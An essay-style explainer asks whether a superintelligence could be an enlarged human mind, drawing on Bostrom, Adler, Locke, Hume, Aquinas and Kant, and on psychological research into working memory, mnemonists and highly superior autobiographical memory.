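# Could a superintelligence be understood as an enhanced human mind?

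## What it means to call a superintelligence an enhanced human mind

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and the arts. No existing system fully meets that description. Philosophers and computer scientists who think one is possible disagree about what kind of mind it would be. Some picture an enhanced human mind that remembers more, reasons faster and makes fewer mistakes. Others expect a fundamentally different kind of mind.

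In this debate, an "enhanced human mind" is a mind with human capacities, organised as they are in humans, but with some or all of those capacities greatly increased. The definition includes the organisation because something can exceed humans in one capacity without being an enhanced human mind, as a library catalogue does by retaining far more than any person. Three capacities illustrate the disagreement well: a vast and reliable memory, an abstract mathematical imagination, and self-inspection, meaning a mind's access to its own states and workings. People have each of these to some extent, and a superintelligence would presumably have much more.

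### Definitions and forms

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, printed in 1965, Good (1964) called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he concluded that such a machine could design a better one and that human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

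Most writers now start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that people care about. In the passage quoted in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), Bostrom leaves open how such an intellect would be built and whether it would have conscious experience, so the definition covers very different things. In an earlier essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) described the possible ways to build a superintelligence as a spectrum, ranging from techniques that don't draw on biology to whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan an actual brain slice by slice and run the reconstruction on a computer.

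Writers also differ on how capable a system must be to count as a superintelligence. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an online work on advanced AI, requires it to outperform the collective expertise of humanity, while Good required only that it outperform any single person. These standards are far apart. An intellect that matched the best specialist in every field would be unlike anyone who has ever lived, but it might know no more than a well-staffed university.

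Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His example is a brain emulation that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological brain and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform anything that exists now, such as the scientists of an imaginary Earth with a million times the present population. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind, and the quality of its thinking is vastly better. One way to picture it is as a mind with a talent that no human has and that is as useful as language.

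Wilks (2019), in *Danger Ahead With AI*, objects that speed cannot be enough for superintelligence, because very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them superintelligent. This is right about speed alone, but Bostrom's speed superintelligence starts with all the abilities of a human intellect, while a calculator can only do arithmetic.

Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to understand as an enhanced human mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares the forms to ways of being a better baker, who can bake cakes faster, bake more of them, or bake better ones. Multiplying speed or number by ten has a clear meaning, but the guide acknowledges that multiplying quality by ten is much less clear, especially when there are several ways of improving it. So a speed superintelligence is more or less by definition an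 enlarged human mind, and a collective one is at least an enlarged human institution, but it remains open whether a quality superintelligence is an enlarged version of either. Bostrom also blurs the line between the collective and quality forms by allowing that a collective might become a single mind of higher quality if its members were integrated closely enough.

### More human thought, or something else

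Erler and Müller observe that people typically explain superintelligence as "more of the same", meaning more human general intelligence. There is a good case for this. Human thought is already general, since people have worked out number theory and quantum mechanics with brains that evolved for neither. Often they seem to be held back only by a lack of time, working memory or years to live, and with more of these, the same kind of thinking should take them further. Good found it fairly probable that if anyone could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, a machine at double the cost could be ultraintelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly argues that engineers could extend whatever method first reached the human level. And a fast brain emulation, if it is possible, is hard to describe as anything other than a faster human mind.

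The opposing view is that a superintelligence might rely on capacities that humans lack entirely, which no enlargement of the human mind could produce. Evolution fitted the human brain to a particular way of life, and enlarging the brain might only enlarge its habits and blind spots along with its strengths. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom thought that better architectures and learning algorithms might give machines a more important advantage than extra processing power and memory. Good held a version of each view. He expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine in their own image, probably around a vast artificial neural network that would learn somewhat as a child does. He wrote of the later machines, which earlier machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

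Present AI systems are the obvious place to look for evidence, and most general-purpose ones are built on a language model, an AI system trained to predict text. Given some text, the model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The parameters start out random. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the actual next words in an enormous body of writing and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Any information the trained model has about grammar, chemistry or Roman history is stored in the parameters, mostly spread across them, with no separate entry for each fact. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, solve problems and use other software.

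A language model fits neither picture neatly. It is trained on human writing, but its machinery is nothing like a brain in its history or its needs. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) focus mainly on the machinery. They distinguish "familiar" intelligence, which works as ours does, from "strange" intelligence, which combines superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few humans would make. They also distinguish outward familiarity, where a system behaves as a person would, from inward familiarity, where it also uses the same mechanisms to do so.

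Chilson and Schwitzgebel's best example comes from programs that label images. Researchers found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a program mislabel a picture. Many critics concluded that such programs had learned nothing real about the objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer a later finding by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose experiments indicated that the programs respond consistently to features of the data that people do not see. The programs mostly label pictures as people would, but they use a different process. This is decent evidence that a system can behave in familiar ways while working very differently inside. It does not establish that such a system could do anything a greatly enhanced human mind could not, which the opposing view requires.

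Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue against an assumption that both views tend to share, that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and no privileged way of weighting them, so any single score will be partly arbitrary. An intellect that outdid people in every domain would still rank above them on any weighting, so the argument has less force against the definition of superintelligence. It has more force when applied to systems that are still developing toward superintelligence, and are far ahead of people in some respects and behind in others. It also applies to the phrase "more intelligence", which has no definite meaning until someone specifies which capacities have increased. This is a reason to consider capacities one at a time.

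### Degree, kind and the case in between

A superintelligence could differ from a human mind in degree or in kind, but these may not be the only options. In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), the philosopher Mortimer Adler considered how humans differ from other animals and found that he needed more than these two categories. He later restated his classification in *Intellect* (an excerpt was reissued in 2020).

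Two things *differ in degree* when they share a property and one has more of it. Adler's example is two airport runways, one longer than the other. Two things *differ in kind* when one has a property that the other lacks altogether. Adler calls a difference in kind *superficial* if an underlying difference in degree produces it, and *radical* if no underlying difference in degree explains it. The standard example of a superficial difference is ice, water and steam. People can walk on ice, swim in water and breathe in steam, but all three are the same substance with its molecules moving differently. Steadily heated water only gets hotter until it reaches its boiling point, when it starts turning to steam.

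Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a commentary on Adler's book, sets the middle case out more exactly. Let *P* be a property that comes in degrees, such as temperature, and *Q* one that a thing either has or lacks, such as being a gas. Suppose that *x* has *Q* and *y* does not. The difference is superficial if there is a threshold *θ* such that

*P*(*y*) < *θ* < *P*(*x*),

and being above *θ* is sufficient for having *Q*. Sufficiency is the important word. A radical difference may still have a continuum beneath it, and a certain amount of *P* may even be necessary for *Q*. What makes the difference radical is that no amount of *P* is enough. Applied to minds, this means that a superintelligence might need far more memory or speed than a human has and still differ radically from an enlarged human, because something else was needed as well.

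Adler had trouble finding a radical difference in the physical world and declined to offer an example, because somebody would probably find a difference in degree underneath it. Economos lists being left-handed among the properties that do not come in degrees. Gloves are an everyday example, since making a left glove larger or thicker never turns it into a right one. The two differ in arrangement, which is not mysterious, whereas Adler's own candidate for a radical difference was rather mysterious. He thought that human conceptual thought differs radically from anything in other animals, and argued that it must have an immaterial source. To his credit, he also named a result that would count against him, a machine able to converse as plausibly as a person. Language models now converse well enough to put the immaterial source in serious doubt. Their success doesn't settle whether a brain of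 the ape type would have reached conceptual thought merely by growing, or needed a new arrangement too.

In the middle case, a difference can be one of both degree and kind. A child who sounds out each word slowly enough will forget the start of a sentence before reaching the end, and will not understand it. With practice the child reads faster, and at some point sentences begin to make sense. Understanding them is a new ability, but much of the underlying change was in speed. Someone who described the change as a new ability and someone who described it as a steady gain in speed would both be right. A superintelligence might likewise do things that no human can do at all and still be, in the relevant respect, a human mind improved by degrees until new abilities appeared.

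Adler also warned that a difference in degree can look like a difference in kind when the gap is wide and no intermediate cases are available. A machine that went quickly from below human level to far above it could easily look different in kind for this reason.

Two of Economos's objections to the classification also apply here. First, taken literally, it makes every individual thing radically different from every other, since each has its own place in space and time, so anyone using it has to say which properties count. Second, some apparent examples of radical difference depend on the chosen description. A gas has a temperature and a single molecule does not, but that is because physicists define temperature only for collections of molecules. Similarly, whether "understanding a proof" comes in degrees depends a good deal on how one describes understanding. The strength of a claim of radical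 difference therefore depends on how well it specifies which quantity someone tried to increase and what failed to appear.

### Two ways for a capacity to be separable

A capacity can be separable in the sense that it exists without the rest of a human mind. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, had a superhuman capacity of this sort and could do almost nothing else. In a second, more demanding sense, a capacity is separable if a human mind could gain it and otherwise stay the same. This second sense is relevant to whether a person could become a superintelligence one capacity at a time.

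Erler and Müller define human enhancement as technology that improves someone's functioning beyond the normal or gives them capabilities that unenhanced people lack. They note that many writers distinguish enhancements from tools. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on a calculator gets the right answer but has not become better at multiplication, because the calculator did the multiplication. (They also mention the extended mind thesis, which disagrees and holds that some tools may count as parts of their user's mind.) On the usual view, a person does not gain a chess computer's ability by having one on the desk.

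Neither sense implies the other. Deep Blue's chess ability existed by itself, but it does not follow that a surgeon could install it in a grandmaster without changing the rest of the grandmaster's thinking. Conversely, Erler and Müller describe a device that would stimulate the brain to strengthen a person's ability to focus. The extra focus might well be an addition to a mind otherwise unchanged, but it could not exist apart from a person.

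### Four questions for any capacity

These distinctions lead to four questions. Mental arithmetic, in which machines overtook people long ago, gives an easy first trial of them.

1. Does the capacity have a human counterpart that varies in amount? Arithmetic does. Some people calculate faster and more accurately than others, so there is a scale to extend.

2. Does increase alone produce the superhuman form, or does it take another mechanism? Nobody can work out a hundred digits of pi unaided in their head, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark, but a person with enough patience and somewhere reliable to keep the intermediate results could do it by schoolroom methods. Increase looks sufficient here, even though a calculator's circuits in fact work differently.

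3. Can it be separated, in either sense? Calculators settle the first sense. The second is less certain, since owning a calculator does not count and a built-in one might change how its owner thinks about numbers generally.

4. Can humans follow what it produces? For a single long multiplication they can, with paper and an hour to spare. A calculation of a trillion steps is another matter: each step is within a child's reach, and no one could live long enough to check them all.

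## Imagining a greater mind by enlarging our own

Nobody has met a superintelligence, so people usually describe one by starting from their own minds. They take a capacity of their own, such as memory, remove a limit on it, such as forgetting, and suppose that a greater mind has what remains. Bostrom arrives at his speed superintelligence this way, by removing the limit on a human intellect's speed. Philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries used the same method to form ideas of angels and of God, and some of them saw its weaknesses clearly. Most of their arguments don't depend on theology, because they concern what a human can work out about any mind greater than a human one.

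### Locke's angels

The clearest example is the account of memory that the English philosopher John Locke gave in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume I* (1690). Locke distinguished two ways a mind can keep an idea. In *contemplation*, the mind holds the idea in view. In *memory*, it revives an idea that has dropped out of view, aware of having had it before. Locke called memory a storehouse, but he thought that an idea out of view exists nowhere and that the mind keeps only a power to revive it. People need this power because their minds are too narrow to hold many ideas in view at once.

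On this account, ordinary memory loses some ideas completely and retrieves others too slowly to be useful. Both defects vary from person to person, and even people with the best memories lose ideas unless something refreshes them.

Locke next considers the French mathematician Blaise Pascal. He had heard that Pascal, until illness damaged his memory, "forgot nothing of what he had done, read, or thought" since reaching the age of reason. Locke admitted that this sounds almost incredible to people who measure everyone else by themselves, and the story was probably exaggerated as people retold it. Still, it describes a human mind that forgets nothing but is otherwise unchanged.

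Locke then supposed that some angels might keep before them, "as in one picture, all their past knowledge at once". Pascal's memory, if the story is true, already held everything, but Locke noted that Pascal still had his ideas one after another, as everyone does. We can imagine Pascal's memory by removing the losses from our own, but to imagine an angel's we must also remove succession, which is part of how human remembering works.

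By Locke's definitions, the angels hardly have memory at all, because a mind can revive an idea only if the idea has gone out of view, and theirs never do. They have contemplation, extended to everything they have ever thought. In modern terms, Pascal combined a perfect long-term memory with an ordinary working memory, the small store that holds what a mind is using at the moment, while an angel's working memory is as large as its whole past. A person remembers a name by searching for it, and reasons by bringing one consideration to mind after another, but an angel would never have to search. This suggests more than a difference in degree, although one can imagine holding ten ideas in view, then a hundred, then all of them. Locke leaves open whether an angel would still have new thoughts one after another, adding each to those already in view.

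His grounds also change between the steps. For Pascal, he had a report about an actual man. For the angels, he relied on theology. He took God's omniscience to prove that a mind can have everything before it at once, and he held that God can share his perfections with other spirits as far as finite beings are capable of them. But a sceptic would ask how far that is. Without the theology, Pascal's example gives no reason to think that the angels' kind of knowledge is possible.

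### Doubling what one knows

Locke thought that people form their idea of God in the same way. Someone who knows a few things can imagine knowing twice as many, and can keep doubling that, just as they can always add to a number. They can also imagine knowing each thing more perfectly, with all its causes, consequences and relations. They do the same for power and duration, join the idea of infinity to each, and combine the results.

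The arithmetic suits a superintelligence better than it suits God. Starting from *k* known things, *n* doublings give

2ⁿ × *k*,

so thirty doublings multiply a person's knowledge by more than a billion. Enough doublings will pass any finite total, but no number of them reaches infinity, which is why Locke has to supply infinity as a further idea. Thomas Hobbes, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Religion*, had already objected that whatever people imagine is finite, and that they therefore have no positive idea of an infinite God. A superintelligence escapes this objection, since it would only have to exceed people by a large finite amount.

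The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave nearly the same account in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He wrote that people reach the idea of God by considering how their own minds work and then "augmenting, without limit, those qualities of goodness and wisdom". He saw this as one instance of a general rule that the imagination can only combine, rearrange, enlarge or diminish materials from experience, as when someone joins gold to a mountain and thinks of a golden mountain. He invited anyone who disagreed to produce an idea with some other origin.

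Hume did allow one odd exception. A person who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade from the shades on either side of it. Imagining a greater mind is harder because it lies beyond the range we know, so we have no example above it to check our guess against.

Leibniz, in *Theodicy*, made a stronger claim than Locke or Hume. He held that God's perfections are those of our own souls, which God possesses without limit, and he compared God to an ocean of which people have received only drops. Locke and Hume were explaining how people form their idea of God, whereas Leibniz was claiming that God's mind really has what ours have. Locke did not go that far. He believed that God's nature is simple, although people can only form their idea of God by combining several others, and he added that nobody knows God's inner nature, or even that of a pebble or a fly.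 Enlargement could therefore be the only way to form an idea of a greater mind and still produce a wrong one.

The ocean differs from a drop in more than size, which complicates Leibniz's comparison. Though it is only a large amount of water, it has tides and currents, which no drop has. In Adler's terms, this is a superficial difference in kind, and someone who knew only drops would have trouble predicting it.

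The *Enquiry* may not give Hume's settled opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had told a correspondent in 1743 that God is unknown to us, and that religious enthusiasts make God easier to comprehend by making him resemble themselves. Later in the *Enquiry* he wrote that God bears much less analogy to any other being than the sun does to a wax candle. His view here is close to that of Hobbes, who compared our idea of God to a blind man's idea of fire. The blind man knows that something warms him, but not what kind of thing it is. His idea of fire is limited but has some use, because he can still find out how close to sit. People might know a superintelligence in this way, by its effects, without being able to picture its thinking.

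### Intellects that do not reason in steps

An older tradition held that a greater intellect would differ from ours in kind, not only in scale. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, set out this view in question 58 of the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*. Human beings reason *discursively*, moving from what they know to a conclusion they did not yet have. A person told that all metals conduct electricity and that copper is a metal takes a further step to conclude that copper conducts electricity. An angel, as Aquinas describes it, sees the conclusion in the premises as soon as it understands them. It also grasps what is true of copper in grasping what copper is, without building a judgement by joining a subject to a predicate.

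Aquinas thought that angels still think partly in sequence. In his account, an angel understands at once everything that falls under one of its concepts, but has to turn from one concept to another for the rest, and only God understands everything in a single act.

It is hard to say whether this difference is one of degree or of kind. Aquinas attributed the human need for reasoning to the weakness of our intellectual light, and thought that with the angels' full light we too would see at once everything that follows from a principle. That seems to make it a difference of degree, with a threshold above which a mind no longer has to reason. But he also held that angels and human souls differ in species, and that human understanding depends on the senses in a way that angelic understanding does not, so he would not have accepted that more light could turn a human into an angel.

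Locke noticed that people can sometimes see all the parts of a long demonstration at a glance, even though putting them into words would take a good while. This resembles the insight of Aquinas's angels, but Locke explained it by saying that acts of the mind are so quick that many of them seem to crowd into an instant. If he was right, what feels like seeing a conclusion directly may be reasoning too fast to notice, and an observer might not be able to tell a very fast reasoner from an angel. A long enough proof would reveal the difference, because the fast reasoner still needs some time for each step.

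Immanuel Kant drew a similar contrast between human understanding and an *intuitive* understanding in section 77 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Human understanding works with general concepts and depends on the senses to supply particular things. The concept of a dog, for example, leaves open nearly everything about the dog next door, so a person has to go and look. An intuitive understanding would grasp the whole first and proceed to the parts. Kant was thinking of living things, whose organs seem to depend on the whole animal as much as the animal depends on them. People can explain a whole by the interaction of its parts, but where that fails they fall back on the idea of a purpose or design, which an intuitive understanding would not need.

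Kant claimed only that the idea of such an understanding contains no contradiction, not that one exists. He used the idea to show that human understanding is one particular kind, which need not be the only kind. This allows for a mind that no enlargement of ours would produce, but it doesn't explain how such a mind would work. Kant reached the idea by taking a feature of human understanding and denying it, so he still started from the human case.

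### Whether a mind needs successive thoughts

Hume later had two characters debate this in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published after his death. Cleanthes believes that the order of nature proves a designer whose mind resembles the human mind. Demea, who is devout and orthodox, finds the comparison presumptuous, and towards the end of Part III he makes two objections to it.

Demea argues that feelings such as gratitude, resentment, friendship and envy suit creatures in the human situation and help keep them alive and active, so there is no reason to attribute them to a being whose situation is entirely different. He also thinks a supreme intelligence could not contain ideas that come from our unreliable senses. Human thinking is unsteady, passes from one thing to the next and is made up of parts, and he argues that without those features nothing would remain that deserves the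 name of thought. He would still apply the word "thought" to God out of respect, while admitting that nobody knows what it then means.

In Part IV of Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Cleanthes asks how people who call God wholly incomprehensible differ from atheists, who say that the first cause is unknown. Demea answers by contrasting the human soul, in which new opinions and feelings constantly replace old ones, with a God who sees past, present and future in one unchanging act. Cleanthes replies that a mind without distinct and successive ideas has no thought, will or love, and "is no mind at all" (Hume Texts Online). He compares the idea of such a mind to that of a number not composed of anything. Philo, the sceptic, points out that this argument would make almost every respectable theologian an atheist.

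Demea and Cleanthes both think that without succession there is no thought in the human sense. Demea concludes that the word "thought" has some unknown meaning when people apply it to God, and Cleanthes concludes that it does not apply. Neither rules out that something could do by other means what thinking does for us. Cleanthes takes his idea of a mind from the human mind, "for I know of no other", but one kind of mind is a poor basis for deciding what every mind must have. And if Demea cannot grasp what "thought" means when applied to God, he cannot use the word to infer what such a being would do.

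A machine would escape Cleanthes's objection, because computers pass from one state to another as they work. In that respect, a superintelligence running on a computer would be closer to us than Demea's God is. Locke's angels probably escape the objection too, since their ideas are many and distinct and they may go on acquiring more. The exchange therefore rules out much less than Cleanthes supposes. It may rule out a mind in which nothing ever happens, but it leaves open whether a person would recognise the successive states of a greater mind as thoughts.

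### What enlargement leaves out

When people differ in a capacity that can be clearly measured, it makes sense to imagine a mind with more of it than anyone has. This is why the story about Pascal is easy to understand, whether or not it is true. But it is a mistake to treat such an enlargement as a complete description of a greater mind.

One problem is that the procedure cannot show that the list of capacities is complete. Hume accepted that other beings may have many senses of which we can form no conception, just as a person blind from birth has no notion of colour. Locke allowed that God might have made creatures with a thousand other ways of perceiving. He also gave a case in which he could tell that something was missing. He thought that spirits who know more than we do must have a better way of sharing their thoughts than our sounds and signs. Yet he had no idea what it would be,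 because human experience gave him nothing like it to enlarge, and enlarging speech would only make it louder, faster or more precise.

This doesn't show that such capacities exist, since being unable to imagine something is not evidence for it. That inability also matters less for some purposes than Hume's example suggests. People have no sense like a bat's echolocation, but biologists have worked out what it does, and sonar does much the same job for ships. People can often specify a capacity by its results without any idea how it would feel to have it. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Donald Davidson disagreed on the harder question of whether some concepts are entirely beyond human reach.

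The other problem is that a limit may be part of what makes a capacity useful. Locke was hopeful about the memory of angels but much more doubtful about sharper senses. If human hearing were a thousand times sharper, he thought, the noise would never stop, and we would find it harder to sleep or think in the quietest retreat than during a sea battle. A man with eyes like powerful microscopes could study the particles in a clock's spring but be unable to see what time it was. He might not even be able to discuss colours with other people. Locke credited God with fitting our senses to our way of life. A biologist would now credit evolution, but the clock example works with either explanation.

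His remedy was a guess that some spirits can reshape their sense organs to suit what they are looking at, so that they see the particles in the blood at one moment and the whole animal at the next. These spirits would benefit from control over their sight as well as from its sharpness. A person with a microscope has a little of this control, because they can put the microscope down. So even an increase in one capacity may be worth having only if another capacity comes with it.

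The same could be true of memory. Suppose that a mind looks for connections by comparing every item it has in view with every other. With *n* items there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs to compare, which is 499,500 for a thousand items and 1,999,000 for two thousand. Doubling what is in view roughly quadruples the work. An angel with its whole past before it would therefore need to be enormously fast, or would need some way of going straight to the items that matter. More speed is another enlargement. A better way of finding things could well be a change in how the mind is organised, and then the result would no longer count as an enhanced human mind.

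Locke observed that people with ready memories and plenty of wit do not always have the clearest judgement. Wit brings together ideas that resemble each other, while judgement separates ideas that differ slightly, and a person can be good at one and bad at the other. This is only a casual observation, and the modern evidence on people with exceptional memories is a better guide, but it is reason enough to doubt that giving an ordinary person an angel's memory would also give them an angel's understanding.

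### The warning against picturing a person

People who imagine a mind with one capacity enlarged also tend to keep the rest of the person without noticing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, warned against this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He argued that people predict each other largely by putting themselves in the other person's position, using their own brain as a model of the other person's. This works because human brains are built to nearly the same plan, but it is so automatic that people also do it with things built to a different plan or to no plan at all.

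Yudkowsky's example was an old science-fiction magazine cover showing an alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never reasoned that a creature with a separate evolutionary history would desire human women. He treated the woman's attractiveness as a property of her rather than as his own reaction to her. In Yudkowsky's view, human minds make up a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and "an AI" could refer to almost any of the others.

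This is close to Demea's point about gratitude and envy, but it adds an evolutionary explanation of why those feelings suit human circumstances. It applies most directly to motives. Someone who pictures a superintelligence as an extremely clever person will expect it to be proud, bored, or resentful of taking orders, but none of these traits follows from being clever.

Locke could have replied that we have nowhere else to start. He apologised for his guess about the eyes of spirits, but doubted that anyone could imagine the knowledge of angels except in proportion to what they find in themselves, because "our thoughts can go no further than our own". If he was right, following a warning against using the human case would mean not thinking about the subject at all.

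He was probably right about imagining a mind from the inside, but people also understand many things they cannot imagine being. Biologists, for example, predict the effects of natural selection without putting themselves in its position. Yudkowsky's own answer was that engineers can predict a system they have designed to be predictable, such as a chip that adds numbers. This helps less with language models, because nobody designed their inner workings in advance. These models learn from human writing, so comparing them with people often predicts their behaviour quite well, but it can be a bad guide to what goes on inside them, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's image-labelling programs illustrate.

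The human case is safest as a source of guesses, each of which needs its own justification before it is applied to another kind of mind. For example, any finite mind with a vast memory would need some way of finding the relevant item, because it would run short of time without one, but there is no similar reason to expect it to be vain about its memory.

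## Vast and reliable memory

A memory can be good because it holds a great deal (*capacity*), recalls it accurately (*reliability*), or makes many things available at once (*simultaneous access*). Locke gave his angels all three qualities. People are often strong in one and weak in another, and computers have them in different proportions from people. A superintelligence's memory may therefore be an enlarged human memory in one respect and something else in another.

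### How human memory works

Human working memory holds a small amount of information for a short time. Noba's textbook chapter *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)* illustrates it with the example of multiplying 24 by 17 in your head, which requires remembering that ten 24s make 240 while working out that seven make 168. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, an overview of the field, the contents of working memory last about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing them, as people do when they repeat a phone number under their breath.

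Psychologists usually measure working memory in *chunks*, groups of items that memory handles as one unit. The letters C, A and T are three chunks to a child learning the alphabet and one chunk to an adult who reads them as a word. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven chunks, though he meant the number partly as a rhetorical device. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) brought together many kinds of evidence that the limit is lower, at three to five chunks.

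Rehearsal explains some of the gap between these figures. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan prevented people from rehearsing. People recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned together, so they recalled twice as many words when the chunks were pairs. Some researchers doubt that the number of items is fixed. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* outlines their theory, in which working memory shares a limited resource among any number of items, and each new item makes the others less precise. On either view, nobody can hold more than a handful of unrelated things clearly in mind.

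To last longer, information has to enter long-term memory, which psychologists call *encoding*. People encode new material best when they can connect it with something they already know. They later recall it by reconstructing it, unlike a computer opening a file. Someone remembering last year's birthday dinner combines a few fragments with general knowledge of how such dinners go, and may include a friend who actually came the year before. *Cognitive and neural mechanisms underlying false memories* describes this kind of misattribution and a related error in which people vividly remember an event they only imagined. False memories can feel just like true ones because the same process produces both.

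### What practice enlarges

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), by K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, describes the best-known attempt to expand working memory. It reported that more than 230 hours of practice raised one student's digit span, the longest string of random digits he could repeat in order after hearing it once, from 7 to 79. The student was Faloon himself, whom Ericsson later described in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as a very typical undergraduate.

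Chase and Ericsson (1979) explained Faloon's method when he had reached 70 digits. An experimenter read out one digit a second. If Faloon repeated the string correctly, the next one was a digit longer, and if he failed, it was a digit shorter. After half of the trials, he described what he had been thinking. At first he rehearsed the digits, but on the fifth day he started turning them into running times, because he was a good long-distance runner. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the digits didn't make a plausible time, he used ages or dates. For example, he remembered 893 as the age of a very old man, 89.3.

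This turned each group of three or four digits into a single chunk, but it cannot explain the whole improvement. Someone who can hold seven chunks of at most four digits should get stuck at 7 × 4 = 28 digits. Faloon got past that number by arranging his groups into larger groups. Suppose that a person can manage *b* units at each level of such an arrangement, and that each of the lowest units contains *c* digits. With *L* levels, the person can store

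*b*ᴸ × *c*

digits. If *b* and *c* are both four, one level holds 16 digits, two levels hold 64 and three hold 256, and the person never handles more than four things at a time. Faloon's own arrangement was less regular than this, but it worked on the same principle.

Chase and Ericsson found traces of the arrangement in how long he took to answer questions. They gave him one group of digits and asked for the group before or after it. He needed 4.4 seconds on average if the two groups belonged to the same larger group, and 10.0 seconds if they did not. They also studied a woman who turned digits into dates and times of day but never arranged them in levels, and she stopped improving at about 18 digits.

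Faloon's working memory does not seem to have grown. He almost never rehearsed more than six digits at once, and after some early trouble with five groups he never combined more than four. The strongest evidence is that his span fell back to about six when Chase and Ericsson gave him letters instead of digits after three months of practice. A larger working memory would have helped him with letters too, but his stock of running times could not. Most of this evidence comes from one man, although another runner learned his system and improved at least as quickly.

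In later work, Chase and Ericsson proposed that working memory does expand with skill in one sense, because experts can retrieve what they need from long-term memory quickly enough to use it directly. This is compatible with the result for letters, because fast retrieval partly substitutes for a larger working memory only within the expert's subject. Outside that subject, the expert can still hold only a few chunks.

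Long-term memory capacity can also grow enormously while working memory stays the same. Chao Lu set a world record by memorising 67,890 decimals of pi, yet Hu, Ericsson and colleagues found that his digit span was normal (*Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span*).

### Memory champions

Faloon might have had an unusual brain, and so might the people who win memory competitions. *Routes to remembering* (Maguire, Valentine and colleagues, 2002) compared ten exceptional memorisers, eight of them leading competitors at the World Memory Championships, with ten ordinary people. The memorisers did not score higher on tests of general ability, and brain scans showed no structural differences between the groups.

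Maguire and colleagues then scanned both groups while they studied three-digit numbers, faces and magnified snowflakes. Afterwards the participants had to pick out the items they had seen, for a maximum score of 30. The memorisers averaged 25.9 on the numbers against 18.5 for the others, but only 27.6 against 25.7 on the faces. Both groups averaged 19.7 on the snowflakes, which are hard to put into words. One would expect these results if the memorisers had a technique that suits some materials better than others.

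Nine of the ten memorisers used the *method of loci*, a technique also used by ancient Greek and Roman orators. The memoriser imagines walking along a familiar route and leaving a picture of each item at a landmark, then retraces the route to recall the items. While studying, the memorisers showed extra activity in brain regions that people use to find their way, even when the items were snowflakes. Ten people is a small sample for detecting differences in brain structure, but a later comparison of 23 champions with 23 matched controls also found none.

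*Mnemonic training reshapes brain networks to support superior memory* (Dresler, Shirer and colleagues, 2017), which included that comparison, also tested whether ordinary people could learn the skill. The researchers divided 51 people with no memory training into three groups. One group learned the method of loci in half-hour daily sessions over 40 days, another practised working-memory exercises over the same period, and the third did no training. According to Neuroscience News' *Memory Brain Hack*, everyone could initially recall about 26 to 30 words from a list of 72. The loci group later recalled 35 more on average, the working-memory group 11 more and the untrained group 7 more. The working-memory exercises therefore added only about four words to the gain from retaking the test. After four months without further training, the loci group still recalled over 22 more words than at the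 start.

The training also made patterns of communication between the trainees' brain regions more like those of the champions, but it didn't make the trainees better at remembering in general. William Shirer, one of the lead authors, told Goldman that the champions lose their car keys as often as anyone else (*Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections, scientists say*). The technique works by encoding words as places and images, which people remember well, so it only helps with things people deliberately encode that way.

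### People who remember nearly every day

A few people remember far more than others without using any technique. Given a date from decades ago, they can often say what day of the week it was and what they did. Psychologists call this *highly superior autobiographical memory*. The systematic review *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* describes the first modern case, a woman known as AJ, who wrote to researchers at 34 because she found her constant remembering "totally exhausting". Among the people psychologists have been able to test, those like her come closest to Locke's story about Pascal.

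People with highly superior autobiographical memory differ from Pascal in that their ability covers their own lives and events they lived through, but not everything they read or think. In a 2012 study by Aurora LePort and colleagues, a group of them performed about as well as other people on most standard laboratory tests of memory.

People with exceptional autobiographical memories seem to be better at keeping memories, rather than at forming them. In *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016) asked such people and a comparison group about events from one week, one month, one year and ten years earlier. Both groups recalled the same number of events from the previous week. The people with exceptional memories recalled more at all the longer delays, and their accounts were very consistent when the researchers asked about the same events a month later.

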